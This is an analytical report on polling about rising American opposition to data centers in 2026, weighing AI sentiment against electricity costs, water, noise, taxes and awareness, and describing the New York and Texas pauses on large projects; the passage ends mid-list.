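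The ratings of the developers are better evidence for the institute's view. People distrusted the companies behind data centers more than the companies behind landfills, and making the buildings quieter would not change that. But distrust of a developer can come from secrecy about a particular project as easily as from dislike of AI. Cole herself suggests that people see the developers as opportunistic because they bring few local benefits.

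An earlier survey by the same institute suggests that few people raise AI unprompted, but most say it matters when asked about it. The University of Virginia researchers surveyed about 3,200 adults in June. Asked to explain their views in their own words, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment". The researchers also listed five possible influences, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had affected their judgment.

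The National Security Institute has its own interest in the subject, since it considers data centers essential to national security and treats public opposition as an obstacle to American dominance in AI.

### Mentioning AI in the question

Change Research ran a more direct test in April, changing only what its question told people about AI. One version described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other described them only as storing information and processing data.

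National opposition was 4 points higher when the question mentioned AI (55% versus 51%), and local opposition barely differed. If half the voters saw each version, the margin of error for the national difference is also about 4 points, so the effect may be small or absent.

The 4-point difference measures the effect of reminding voters about AI, which may be smaller than AI's full effect on opposition. By April 2026 many voters surely thought of AI when they heard "data center", whichever description they saw, and a reminder does little for people who already have the subject in mind. Change Research is a polling company with no obvious stake in the result, which makes the test more useful than its small effect might suggest.

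### Banking, video and AI training

Public First's August poll for ITIF named the purpose of the data center, which should have a stronger effect than a passing mention of AI. It asked whether the United States should build more of the following:

| Project | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support minus opposition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42 | 24 | +18 |
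| Data centers for storing government data | 37 | 26 | +11 |
| An AI laboratory (offices only) for an American company | 34 | 29 | +5 |
| Data centers for AI training | 31 | 33 | −2 |

Opposition to data centers was 9 points higher when they were for AI training than when they were for banking and video. The gap was 13 points among the youngest adults (38% vs. 25%) and 14 points among people planning to vote Democratic (41% vs. 27%). It was only 5 points among Republican voters (24% vs. 19%), who still favored the AI data centers by a wide margin.

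Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, concluded that the growth in opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general". The poll shows that AI is a less popular purpose for a data center than banking, but it cannot show that concern about AI is growing, because these questions were asked only once.

Even the difference between purposes has more than one explanation. People may assume, often correctly, that a data center for training AI is much larger than one for bank records and uses more electricity and water. They also use online banking, so they may favor a data center that supports it without having anything against AI.

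The AI laboratory helps separate these explanations because offices don't need much power or cooling. In the same poll, 25% opposed an ordinary office complex in their community, while 29% opposed office space for an AI laboratory somewhere in the country. The difference is small, but it may understate the effect of AI, because people usually object less to construction far away than in their own community. Dislike of AI probably reduces support for an office building, but not enough to make it as unpopular as a data center.

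These questions were about construction in America, so the 9-point effect may not apply to a nearby site. In Change Research's test, mentioning AI had only a small effect, which disappeared at the local level. ITIF wants more data centers built and argues in the same release that the country would lose investment and influence by blocking them. It also claims that a majority supports data centers for banking or streaming, but the figure in its own table is 42%.

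### Safety rules as part of the deal

An online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 found the largest apparent effect of AI on opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition fell from 57% to 38% once the data center came with safety rules for AI. The drop was about the same in every party. None of the rules would make a data center quieter or reduce its water use, so the result seems to show that many opponents care mostly about AI.

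The exact questions, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), make the result less impressive. Voters chose between three pairs of packages:

| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow data centers with no AI regulation, or allow no data centers | 21 | 57 | 22 |
| Allow data centers with no AI regulation, or allow them with AI rules | 6 | 73 | 20 |
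| Allow no data centers, or allow them with AI rules | 38 | 47 | 15 |

The 57% who chose a ban in the first question were rejecting both a local data center and a national policy that would add no regulation of AI companies and make users solely responsible for illegal activity. Only 6% of voters chose this combination when the alternative was a data center with rules, so its unpopularity had little to do with the building. Someone with no objection to data centers could have chosen the ban to avoid the policy. Voters weren't asked about a data center alone, so it's unclear whether the rules reduced ordinary opposition or the lack of rules inflated it.

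The package with rules also included job protections, such as retraining for workers. Some voters may have chosen it for those protections and cared little about AI safety. The data center questions also came at the end of a long survey about AI, after voters had considered bioweapons, cyberattacks and the risk of losing control of AI systems. That would make people think harder about safety rules than they would at a zoning hearing.

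When voters could refuse a local data center, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted one with rules. The institute's release also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one with rules, but those figures come from the second choice, in which both options allowed data centers.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents the same survey as evidence that most voters want safety measures rather than a ban or no regulation. A finding that such measures would win over opponents of data centers suits that message. The poll does support the weaker claim that at least some voters would accept a local data center in exchange for rules on AI, though 38% would refuse one even then.

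### The comparison from November 2025

Before most of the 2026 polls, Americans rated data centers much like other large projects. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, designed YouGov's November 2025 survey, which covered four kinds of facility, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives the averages:

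- e-commerce warehouse: 0.61
- automobile factory: 0.57
- data center: 0.51
- petrochemical facility: 0.37

Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers the way they judge other industrial projects, as a mix of benefits and burdens. About two-thirds expected a data center to raise electricity prices, and nearly as many expected it to create long-term jobs.

He then examined which beliefs went along with support. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. That difference fell by about half when he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. The expected effect on the community's quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured.

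This last result is weaker than it looks, because "quality of life" is so broad that people who say a data center would improve it are almost saying that they would welcome the data center. The analysis also included no beliefs about AI, so it could not have shown that AI mattered.

The survey is more useful as a baseline. In November 2025, respondents rated warehouses higher than data centers, as they did in the Virginia experiment, but their average view of a data center was neutral. Americans had already been worried about AI for two years by then, so this neutrality is hard to explain if people have always treated data centers as a symbol of the AI industry. Either they made the connection later, or something else changed their minds.

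### The case against a hidden motive

The blogger Masley, who is worried about the dangers of AI, argued in August 2026 that the backlash is mostly about the buildings. He observed that commentators of every kind attribute it to whatever they were already angry about. He prefers to believe the reasons opponents give, most of which are about water, electricity and other local effects.

He also tested whether people are punishing the technology companies by opposing data centers. In the polling he cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is higher, at 22%, but favorable views of Facebook still exceed unfavorable ones by 13 points. Amazon's warehouses are also popular, even though blocking them would hurt the company directly.

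This is good evidence against a general revolt against big technology companies, but weaker evidence about attitudes to AI, because a person can like Amazon's deliveries and still resent its plans for AI. Masley acknowledges that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, which could be because people dislike AI or because they correctly believe the AI sites are bigger. He also admits that his conclusion is convenient for him, since he has written a lot about exaggerated claims of environmental harm from data centers.

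People's stated reasons are also limited evidence of why they object. Water use is easier to raise at a public meeting than a vague unease about technology, and people do not always know why they dislike something.

### Differences between people and changes over time

The groups most negative about AI are often the groups most opposed to data centers. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, found this pattern in a June poll of Texas voters:

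| Group | Expect AI to hurt the economy (%) | Oppose a data center in their community (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 61 | 71 |
| Independents | 47 | 62 |
| Republicans | 40 | 44 |
| Rural | 55 | 62 |
| Suburban | 54 | 60 |
| Urban | 36 | 45 |

Henson infers that skepticism about AI is probably adding to the opposition, but notes that pollsters did not ask people why they were opposed. The alignment between the two attitudes could have other causes. Rural Texans were also the most likely to have heard a lot about data centers (49%, compared with 36% of urban Texans), and developers are more likely to want rural land. Group averages also don't show whether the rural residents who dislike AI are the same ones who oppose data centers.

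Even if dislike of AI does make people oppose data centers, it may not explain why opposition grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center topline shows the difference clearly when its results are broken down by age:

| Age | Expected harm from AI, spring (%) | Opposed data centers, spring (%) | Change in expected harm (points) | Change in opposition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 53 | 58 | −6 | +12 |
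| 30–49 | 47 | 52 | −5 | +8 |
| 50–64 | 36 | 45 | +4 | +13 |
| 65 and over | 32 | 41 | −2 | +16 |

In the four months after the spring survey, opposition to local data centers rose in every age group, while none of the changes in expected harm from AI was larger than its margin of error. The spring results alone might have suggested that opposition would rise with pessimism about AI, because the two corresponded perfectly across age groups.

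The national totals limit how much new pessimism could have contributed. The confidence interval for the change in expected harm allows for a rise of at most 2.4 points. Even if expected harm rose by that much and every additional pessimist also became an opponent of data centers, that would account for only about a fifth of the 11.8-point rise in opposition.

The totals also show that many opponents were not pessimists about AI. In the summer, 60.6% of adults opposed local data centers and 39.5% expected AI to harm the country. Even if every pessimist was an opponent, 21.1% of adults were opposed without expecting harm, about a third of all opponents. The same subtraction for the spring gives 7.0% of adults, or one in seven opponents. These are minimums, and the true shares are probably higher. Some of these people may still have had complaints about AI, since many respondents expected it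 to do good and harm equally.

AI could still have played an important role. People who had disliked AI for years might have learned only in 2026 that data centers run it, or that they could act on their dislike by opposing a data center. Their opinion of AI would stay the same but have more effect on their view of data centers. The invented figures below show how this could produce the same national result as a rise in opposition that had nothing to do with AI. Both versions assume that 40% of adults were pessimistic about AI throughout.

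| Group | Opposed in spring (%) | Summer, if dislike of AI came to matter more (%) | Summer, if everyone moved by 12 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do harm | 70 | 90 | 82 |
| Everyone else | 35 | 42 | 47 |
| All adults | 49 | 61 | 61 |

Both explanations can also apply to the same person. People put up with noise and higher bills for a hospital or a factory that employs their neighbors. Someone who sees little value in AI has less reason to put up with them for a data center, and might stop objecting if either the burden or the purpose were different. The low local benefits in the Virginia experiment and the preference for banking in the ITIF poll both fit this account.

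A poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, suggests that some people also object for reasons beyond their own neighborhood. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents would oppose a data center near their home, but 49% supported a moratorium on new ones. At least 15% therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near them. They may have been thinking of AI or national electricity demand.

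### Data that could settle the question

The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has some of the necessary data. Because it interviewed the same people more than once, it could compare the change in opposition among those who were pessimistic about AI in March with the change among everyone else. A much larger rise among the pessimists would suggest that dislike of AI had come to matter more. The comparison would have to account for age, party, and the pessimists who were already opposed in March and so could not join the opposition later. The center's published test used how often people used AI, which is a poor measure of their opinion of it.

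An experiment could separate the purpose of a data center from its local effects. Researchers would describe one building with a fixed size, power demand, water use and number of jobs, then tell a random half of respondents that it will train AI and the other half that it will store bank records. They would also vary the local burden at random. Without fixed physical details, people fill in their own and imagine a bigger building when they hear "AI". The German survey experiment on data centers varied several features in this way, so the method is practical. The study would need about 3,100 people, nearly four times as many as the Virginia experiment had, for a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect of purpose.

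A single experiment of this kind would explain differences in support at one moment. To explain the rise in opposition, researchers would have to repeat it with the same descriptions several months later. If opposition grew only for the AI version, AI had become a bigger part of the objection. If it grew equally for the bank's data center, people had turned against the buildings themselves.

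## Why people object, and why opposition grew

In April 2026, Gallup asked people to explain their views of local data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use. Gallup asked this question of its web panel, separately from the March phone poll that found 71% opposed. The table adds details from the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* and Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

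| Opponents' reason | Share (%) | What people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | 50 | Water (18%), energy (18%), farmland, deforestation |
| Quality of life | 22 | Property values, traffic, health, the size of the site |
| Costs | About 20 | Higher utility bills (15%), the cost of living, taxpayers' money |
| Pollution | 16 | Noise, air, water, light, heat |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave several reasons. Most of the remaining objections were about AI. Supporters mainly talked about the economy, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% tax revenue.

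Electricity bills appear far more important when pollsters supply a list of concerns. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) reports that 67% of voters in Milltown Partners' May poll pointed to rising energy bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a July poll of 2,202 registered voters. Its *Data Center National Polling* (2026) shows 77% concerned about bills, but also 77% about deals made without public input, 74% about water and 73% about noise. When large, similar majorities are concerned about each item, it is hard to tell from a list which one matters most.

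Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, showed people two concerns at a time and asked which was bigger. They chose utility costs in 64% of these comparisons, according to its *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026). People may think of water just as easily as electricity, but care more about bills once someone raises them.

Pew's surveys show how these worries grew between January and August. Kennedy gives the share of adults who said data centers were mostly bad for each of five things:

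| Mostly bad for | January (%) | August (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 54 | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 49 | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 24 | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 21 | +9 |

The samples are large enough that each change has a margin of error of only about 2 points. Views on jobs also became less favorable. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in January, 25% said data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15% said mostly bad, but by August the two groups were about equal.

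### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise other customers' bills in two main ways. A utility may build power lines and substations for the data centers and spread the cost over all its customers. Or demand may grow faster than supply, so that every buyer pays more for power.

The second effect is easiest to see at PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM holds auctions that set the price of keeping power plants available for times of peak demand. Electricity suppliers pay this price for each megawatt their customers need at the peak, then pass the cost on. A household that needs 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) would have paid roughly this much a month in the year from June 2025:

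0.003 MW × $269.92 per MW per day × 30.4 days = $24.62

| Year beginning | Auction price per MW per day | Monthly cost to the household |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $28.92 | $2.64 |
| June 2025 | $269.92 | $24.62 |
| June 2026 | $329.17 | $30.02 |

PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centers were responsible for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for the year starting June 2025. At that share, they cost this household about $16 a month. HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic* quotes the monitor as blaming both existing and forecast data centers for "significant increases in costs", which means some households are paying for data centers that do not exist yet and may never open.

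The example applies to a household whose supplier buys everything at the auction price. A utility that owns power plants also receives the auction payments, which can offset much of the cost to its customers. Outside PJM, the effect is often smaller. Bloomberg found that wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighborhoods with data centers, but the wholesale price is only part of a household bill. Bove writes that in most of the country, data centers have probably affected prices less than storm damage and utilities' own investments.

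The industry replies that it will cover its own costs, and OpenAI and Microsoft have both promised to pay for the energy their data centers use. A large customer can lower other people's rates if it pays more toward the existing network than it adds in costs. But a company that pays for its own power line does not offset a higher auction price, which all customers pay. To do that, it would have to add new power supply along with its demand, or cut its use at the peak.

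### Water

How much water a data center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporating water carries heat away cheaply, at a cost of about 0.4 gallons for each kilowatt-hour of heat. Other methods need less water and sometimes more electricity:

| Cooling method | Water use on site | Electricity for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | High, up to about 0.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour of heat | Low |
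| Outside air, with evaporation on hot days | Low for much of the year, higher in summer | Low |
| Sealed pipes and dry coolers | Almost none after filling | High, especially in hot weather |

The term "liquid cooling" can be misleading. A sealed loop may carry heat from the chips without losing water, while a tower outside the building evaporates water to cool the loop.

Clark and Halsey (2026) report in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that a Microsoft site in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in July 2022. That is about 0.1 gallons per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of what it would take to remove all the heat by evaporation. The site still used about as much water that month as 4,500 people use at home, and demand was probably near its yearly peak.

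U.S. data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 50 gallons per American for the year, less than one person typically uses at home in a day. But the national total is a poor guide to the effect on a town whose wells or pipes were already near their limit.

The industry calls worries about water overblown, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have all described plans to use much less water. Switching to dry coolers can solve the local water problem, but it uses more electricity, the other resource opponents most often mention.

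In a December 2025 experiment with 2,247 registered voters, Clark and Halsey found that comparisons for a data center's water or electricity use made little difference to opposition. They were testing some commentators' view that people would object less if they knew how much water other industries use. All the voters read the Iowa figures. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third read similar comparisons for electricity. More than 60% of each group opposed a data center in their area.

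The experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 5 points. The comparisons were also an odd way to reassure people, since 17 Olympic pools and the electricity of 100,000 homes can sound like a lot. A comparison with the town's own water supply might have had more effect, in either direction.

### Noise and generators

Cooling fans run day and night. Backup generators are louder, but operators normally use them only for tests and power failures. If a site generates its own electricity from gas, its engines or turbines may also run around the clock.

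Noise affects the closest homes most. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that produces 70 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 52 at 800 feet, roughly the difference between a vacuum cleaner and a quiet conversation. The sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly at first. A low hum can bother people even when it is within a town's noise limit.

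Developers can use quieter fans, put up sound walls or leave more space around the site, so noise at one data center is weak evidence that another will be noisy. This variation also makes it hard to judge how common the problem is. In the ARI poll, 73% of voters were concerned about industrial noise, but only 16% of opponents' answers to Gallup mentioned any kind of pollution. Most of the public expect data centers to be noisy but have not heard one.

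### Jobs and taxes

A finished data center needs few workers for its cost. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) lists 47 projects announced in Virginia since 2013, with 2,234 jobs and more than $9.6 billion in investment, or one job for every $4.3 million. These figures come from announcements, so what the companies built and how many people they hired may differ.

Building data centers takes many more people than running them. The construction jobs at any one site are temporary, but contractors in Northern Virginia have had continuous work because companies keep building and expanding there. A rural county with a single project can't expect continuous work. The same report puts total data center employment in Virginia at over 13,000.

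States often use tax breaks to attract data centers. *Many People Hate Data Centers* (Taylor, 2026) gives these tax breaks as one reason for the hostility. Virginia waives sales tax for a data center that invests at least $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The exemption is valuable because companies must keep replacing the equipment. At a 6% sales tax, a company would save $60 million on every $1 billion of new servers. Greg LeRoy, the founder of the advocacy group Good Jobs First, estimated about nine years ago that developers received well over $1 million in state subsidies for each permanent job. Briefly's *The tech industry is spending millions to fix data centers' image problem* reports that he thinks the figure is still about right.

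Local governments can still do very well from data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year, or about $3,000 per resident. Stan (2026) points out in *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* that data centers help pay for Virginia's schools. Ashburn, a town in Loudoun with 152 data centers, has new stores, an ice rink and public facilities that SpaceWar describes as signs of the town's wealth. But Loudoun was already rich, and no other county has as many data centers to tax.

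In *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026), opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. Both sides can be right, because Loudoun County collects the property tax, while most of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state. Taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia share the cost of the exemptions but don't benefit from Loudoun's schools.

### Higher bills and new projects as causes of the rise

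None of these effects was new in 2026, so something else must have made more people aware of them, or care more about them, between March and July. No survey or experiment has established the cause, but the competing explanations predict different patterns.

If higher bills caused the growth in opposition, opposition should have grown most where bills rose most. In the PJM region, the June 2026 auction price would have added about $5 a month to the example household's bill, much less than the increase a year earlier. The Politico and Rasmussen polls found opposition still rising in the fall, when it should have eased if people had been blaming data centers for high July bills caused by air conditioning.

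The party results fit this explanation well enough. Democrats and Republicans both pay electricity bills, and in a Pew survey covered by techyes' *43 percent of Americans blame data centers as a major reason* (2026), similar shares of each called data centers a major reason for rising costs. Older people on fixed incomes might find higher bills harder to pay, which would fit the large rise in opposition among those 65 and over, although that rise was not clearly bigger than in other age groups.

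Energy bills probably contributed to opposition, but they are unlikely to be the main reason it rose so quickly. In Pew's surveys, concern about energy costs grew by 12 points, while concern about quality of life grew by 19. In Gallup's March poll, 73% of people who worried about the availability and cost of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who did not. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, at 78% to 52%.

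New projects should have had their strongest effect close to the proposed sites. Most of these sites are in rural areas, particularly in the South and Midwest (Radde, 2026, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*). Rural areas lean Republican, so opposition should have grown more among Republicans than among Democrats. In Annenberg's survey it did, by 3 points, but that difference is far too small to rule out chance.

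Rural residents became more worried about data centers. In Pew's surveys, the share who said data centers were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%, 3 points more than the national rise. But environmental concern also rose by most of that amount in cities and suburbs, where developers plan fewer sites. A University of Illinois and Purdue University survey found that rural residents were also more concerned than others about electricity costs and farmland (Miller, 2026, in *Survey*).

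In Milltown Partners' poll, as Axios describes it, only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. The poll did not measure how many actually live near one, and many others may do so without knowing it. Bove cites a Pew analysis in which 38% of Americans lived within five miles of a data center, while only 23% of Milltown's respondents thought there might be one near them.

Earlier polling in politically competitive areas also found little knowledge of local data centers. In Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers*, 8% said they lived close to a data center and 47% did not know where the local ones were.

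The Milltown result shows that most opponents are not reacting to a building they know. They could still be reacting to a proposal, which the question about nearby data centers may not have captured. Pew's analysis is more helpful because it also covered planned sites. It found that living near a planned or existing site made little difference to people's views. New projects could have caused the national rise in opposition, but mainly through news that reached people far away.

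### News, politicians and low awareness

If news coverage caused the growth in opposition, opposition should have risen in most places and in both parties, which it did. It should also have risen most among people who had recently started hearing about data centers. Between January and August, the share of adults who had heard a lot about them rose from 25% to 35%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 25% to 12%.

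Pew Research Center's *Wave 185* (2026), the topline for January, shows that Pew asked about the effects of data centers only if people had heard of them, but published the results as percentages of all adults. In Pew's trend, the share calling data centers harmful can therefore grow as more people hear about them, even if no one changes their mind.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In January, 67% of people who had heard a lot said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Suppose those two rates stayed the same while awareness grew:

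- January: 0.25 × 67% + 0.50 × 42% = 38%
- August: 0.35 × 67% + 0.53 × 42% = 46%

Greater awareness alone would then have added 8 points to the share worried about energy costs. The same method gives these results for all five effects, using the January figures from the Pew Research Center:

| Mostly bad for | Measured rise (points) | Rise expected from awareness alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 15 | 8 |
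| Home energy costs | 12 | 8 |
| Quality of life nearby | 19 | 6 |
| Local jobs | 9 | 3 |
| Local tax revenue | 9 | 3 |

Growing awareness of data centers could explain about two-thirds of the rise in negative views of their effect on energy costs and half of the rise for the environment, but only a third for quality of life. People who already knew about data centers must also have become more negative, especially about living near them.

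The calculation assumes that people who learn about data centers come to think like those who already knew about them. That may be wrong, since the best-informed group in January included more men, college graduates and people with high incomes. Opponents may also seek out news about data centers, in which case their opposition makes them more aware. And if Pew asked the August questions of people who had heard nothing about data centers, some of the measured rise would come from their answers.

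The age results only partly fit this explanation. Young adults moved mostly out of "neither", as one would expect of people who had not thought about the subject before, but people 65 and over moved mostly out of support. Many of them presumably had a favorable first impression that news reports changed.

Low awareness helps explain why opposition rose so quickly, because people can easily change a view they have hardly thought about. CBS News found that unfamiliarity with data centers contributed to people's unease. More information would not necessarily reassure them, since few people favored data centers at any level of knowledge in the CBS poll, and the best-informed people in Pew's January survey were the most negative.

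The nationwide protests came too late to explain much of Annenberg's result, but local hearings and campaigns had been in the news for months. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes a debate that spread with "striking speed" and cut across party lines. Such coverage is partly a result of opposition, so the two would rise together whether or not coverage also increased opposition.

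Politicians can also shift their supporters' opinions. But Republican opposition rose by 15 points even though President Trump strongly supports data centers. If Republicans had followed him, their opposition should have grown less than Democrats' or even fallen. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who said data centers harm the quality of life nearby also rose from 24% to 42%, almost the same as the national change.

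But Republican voters could also follow Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon, who have both attacked data centers, as Bernie Sanders has on the left. If voters follow prominent critics in their own party, opposition should rise in both parties, so this influence is hard to distinguish from the effect of news. Sanders and DeSantis had already spoken out before the spring wave, so they could explain the later rise only if they became more vocal or reached more people by the summer. Politico's polls, in which opposition grew faster among Democrats, are better evidence for partisan influence than Annenberg's.

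Growing awareness is the best-supported explanation, because Pew measured a large increase in it over roughly the same months. It is also compatible with the other explanations. For example, someone in Oregon might read about electricity bills in Maryland and a politician's attack on a project in Georgia, and come to oppose a local data center even though none has been proposed nearby.

### What residents say would change their minds

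The University of Virginia's June survey asked people who did not support a local data center how large a tax rebate would win them over. In the scenario, a technology company was negotiating with the local government over a one-time payment to every resident. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 for people with household incomes under $75,000 to $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 for those above that. This does not necessarily mean that richer people dislike data centers more, since a given sum matters less to them.

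The University of Virginia researchers estimate that paying everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. That is more than the average investment in the 47 Virginia projects, about $204 million, though a modern campus can cost many billions. The payments would win over only about half of the people who were not already supporters. If they all kept their word, total support would rise from about 17% to nearly 60%.

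People might not accept the payments they named in the survey. Nobody had to live next to the data center or give up any money, so a person could name a high price to bargain or a low one without thinking about the noise. An answer above $1 million is probably a refusal rather than a price. In a real negotiation, some residents would also see the payment as a bribe, and others would doubt they would ever receive it.

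Loudoun County's actual data center revenue provides a rough comparison. At $3,000 per resident per year, it adds up to more than the median price in less than four years. Yet Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia are also resisting new projects. Lower taxes and better schools are less visible than a check, and residents may feel they have already accepted their share of data centers.

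Money could also go to the community instead of to each resident. The UVA National Security Institute tested this by randomly assigning people to one of four conditions and asking for their views before and after. This design can show whether an offer changes support, which is more useful than asking people which offer they like. But it cannot reproduce the distrust of developers that people showed in the institute's other experiment.

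The same distrust appears in Third Way's *What's in it for me*, where participants expected someone to benefit from data centers, "just not them". One complained that companies take large tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs. Promising more jobs would probably do little to persuade someone who thinks this way, unless the developer had to return the tax break if it failed to create them.

Voters support rules that bind the companies. In polling by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 56% supported the technology companies' pledge to pay the full cost of their power, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law. Only 15% thought the voluntary promise was enough. In ARI's poll, 74% wanted large data centers to disclose their electricity use. But a person can support these rules and still oppose a data center nearby.

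Climate Power did ask about the buildings themselves, and found that people supported data centers powered by clean energy but opposed those powered by gas or coal. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) calls voters' views "deeply fluid" and urges officials to favor wind and solar. The result suits the group's campaign, and the question drew attention to the power source. At a real hearing, people would also consider the water supply, the tax break and the view from the nearest houses.

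## How New York and Texas paused large projects

The pauses that Governors Hochul and Abbott ordered began less than three weeks apart. New York withheld state environmental permits, while Texas first withheld grid connections and, seven weeks later, environmental permits too.

### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

The New York legislature acted before either governor, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4 in the last hours of the session. The bill would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. It passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also add a new article to the state's environmental law and amend its utility law, so some obligations on developers would outlast the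 moratorium. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation would have to report on the effects of data center development, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

Hochul's Executive Order 62 of July 14 applies only to data centers of 50 MW or more, so a 30 MW project would fall under the bill but not the order.

The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to withhold discretionary permits for building or expanding these data centers for up to a year, according to Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. A permit is discretionary when officials must judge whether to grant it, instead of just checking that the applicant meets fixed requirements. The pause also covers applications already filed that the department had not yet deemed complete, as the law firm Cuddy & Feder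 notes in *New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Complete applications can apparently go ahead.

The permit pause binds a state agency, so towns can still hold hearings and approve zoning, utilities can still study connections, and existing data centers can keep running. But a developer with a site and a promise of power may be unable to build without the air permit for backup generators. This may be one reason Kosek and Lee warn developers that the order has a wider effect than a first reading suggests.

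### What New York's agencies must produce

Hochul gave the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, 60 days, until September 12, to open a proceeding on large data centers that connect to the state's electric distribution system. The department must take public comments and work with the environmental agency on a final generic environmental impact statement, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). A generic statement covers a class of projects instead of one site. Under New York's environmental review rules, a later project that meets the statement's conditions can avoid repeating parts of the review, so developers could eventually benefit.

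The order cites electric reliability, rising utility bills, limited grid capacity, fresh water and wider environmental effects. On grid capacity, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that nearly 12 GW of requests were waiting in the state grid operator's queue in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025.

The Rockland County Business Journal reported that Hochul also wanted a working group on connection problems and a decision on whether large water users need new rules. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE, 2026) reproduces the order's full title, which also includes a "Benefits Blueprint to Support Localities." Low local benefits were one of the main weaknesses of data centers in the Virginia experiment, so the blueprint addresses a complaint that cleaner generators would not.

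### What happened to the bill

In July the Rockland County Business Journal predicted that Hochul would veto the legislature's bill because her order already imposed a pause. She appears to have neither signed nor vetoed it by early December. This is not unusual in New York, where the legislature can send the governor a bill months after passing it, and governors decide on many bills in December.

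The legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. The bill passed with two more votes than that in each house, so an override would be possible if almost every supporter voted for it again. But overrides are rare in New York, and the bill expires with the legislative term at the end of the year.

### The Texas queue and Batch Zero

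Requests for power in Texas were about 40 times as large as in New York. In June, ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large users, and data centers accounted for 89% of that total. By August the total had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

Developers will not build most of the projects behind these 474 GW of requests. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that many of the requests may be speculative or duplicates. A company can ask for power at several possible sites and build on only one, or file a request before it has a customer. ERCOT still has to decide which requests to plan for, because other customers could have to pay for lines that nobody needs.

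Batch Zero was ERCOT's answer to this problem. It is a one-time study of how a large group of new users would together affect the reliability of the grid. PUCT approved the rules on June 18. To take part, a user of 75 MW or more had to submit technical studies and other data in July. ERCOT would then place each project in one of three categories by August 7:

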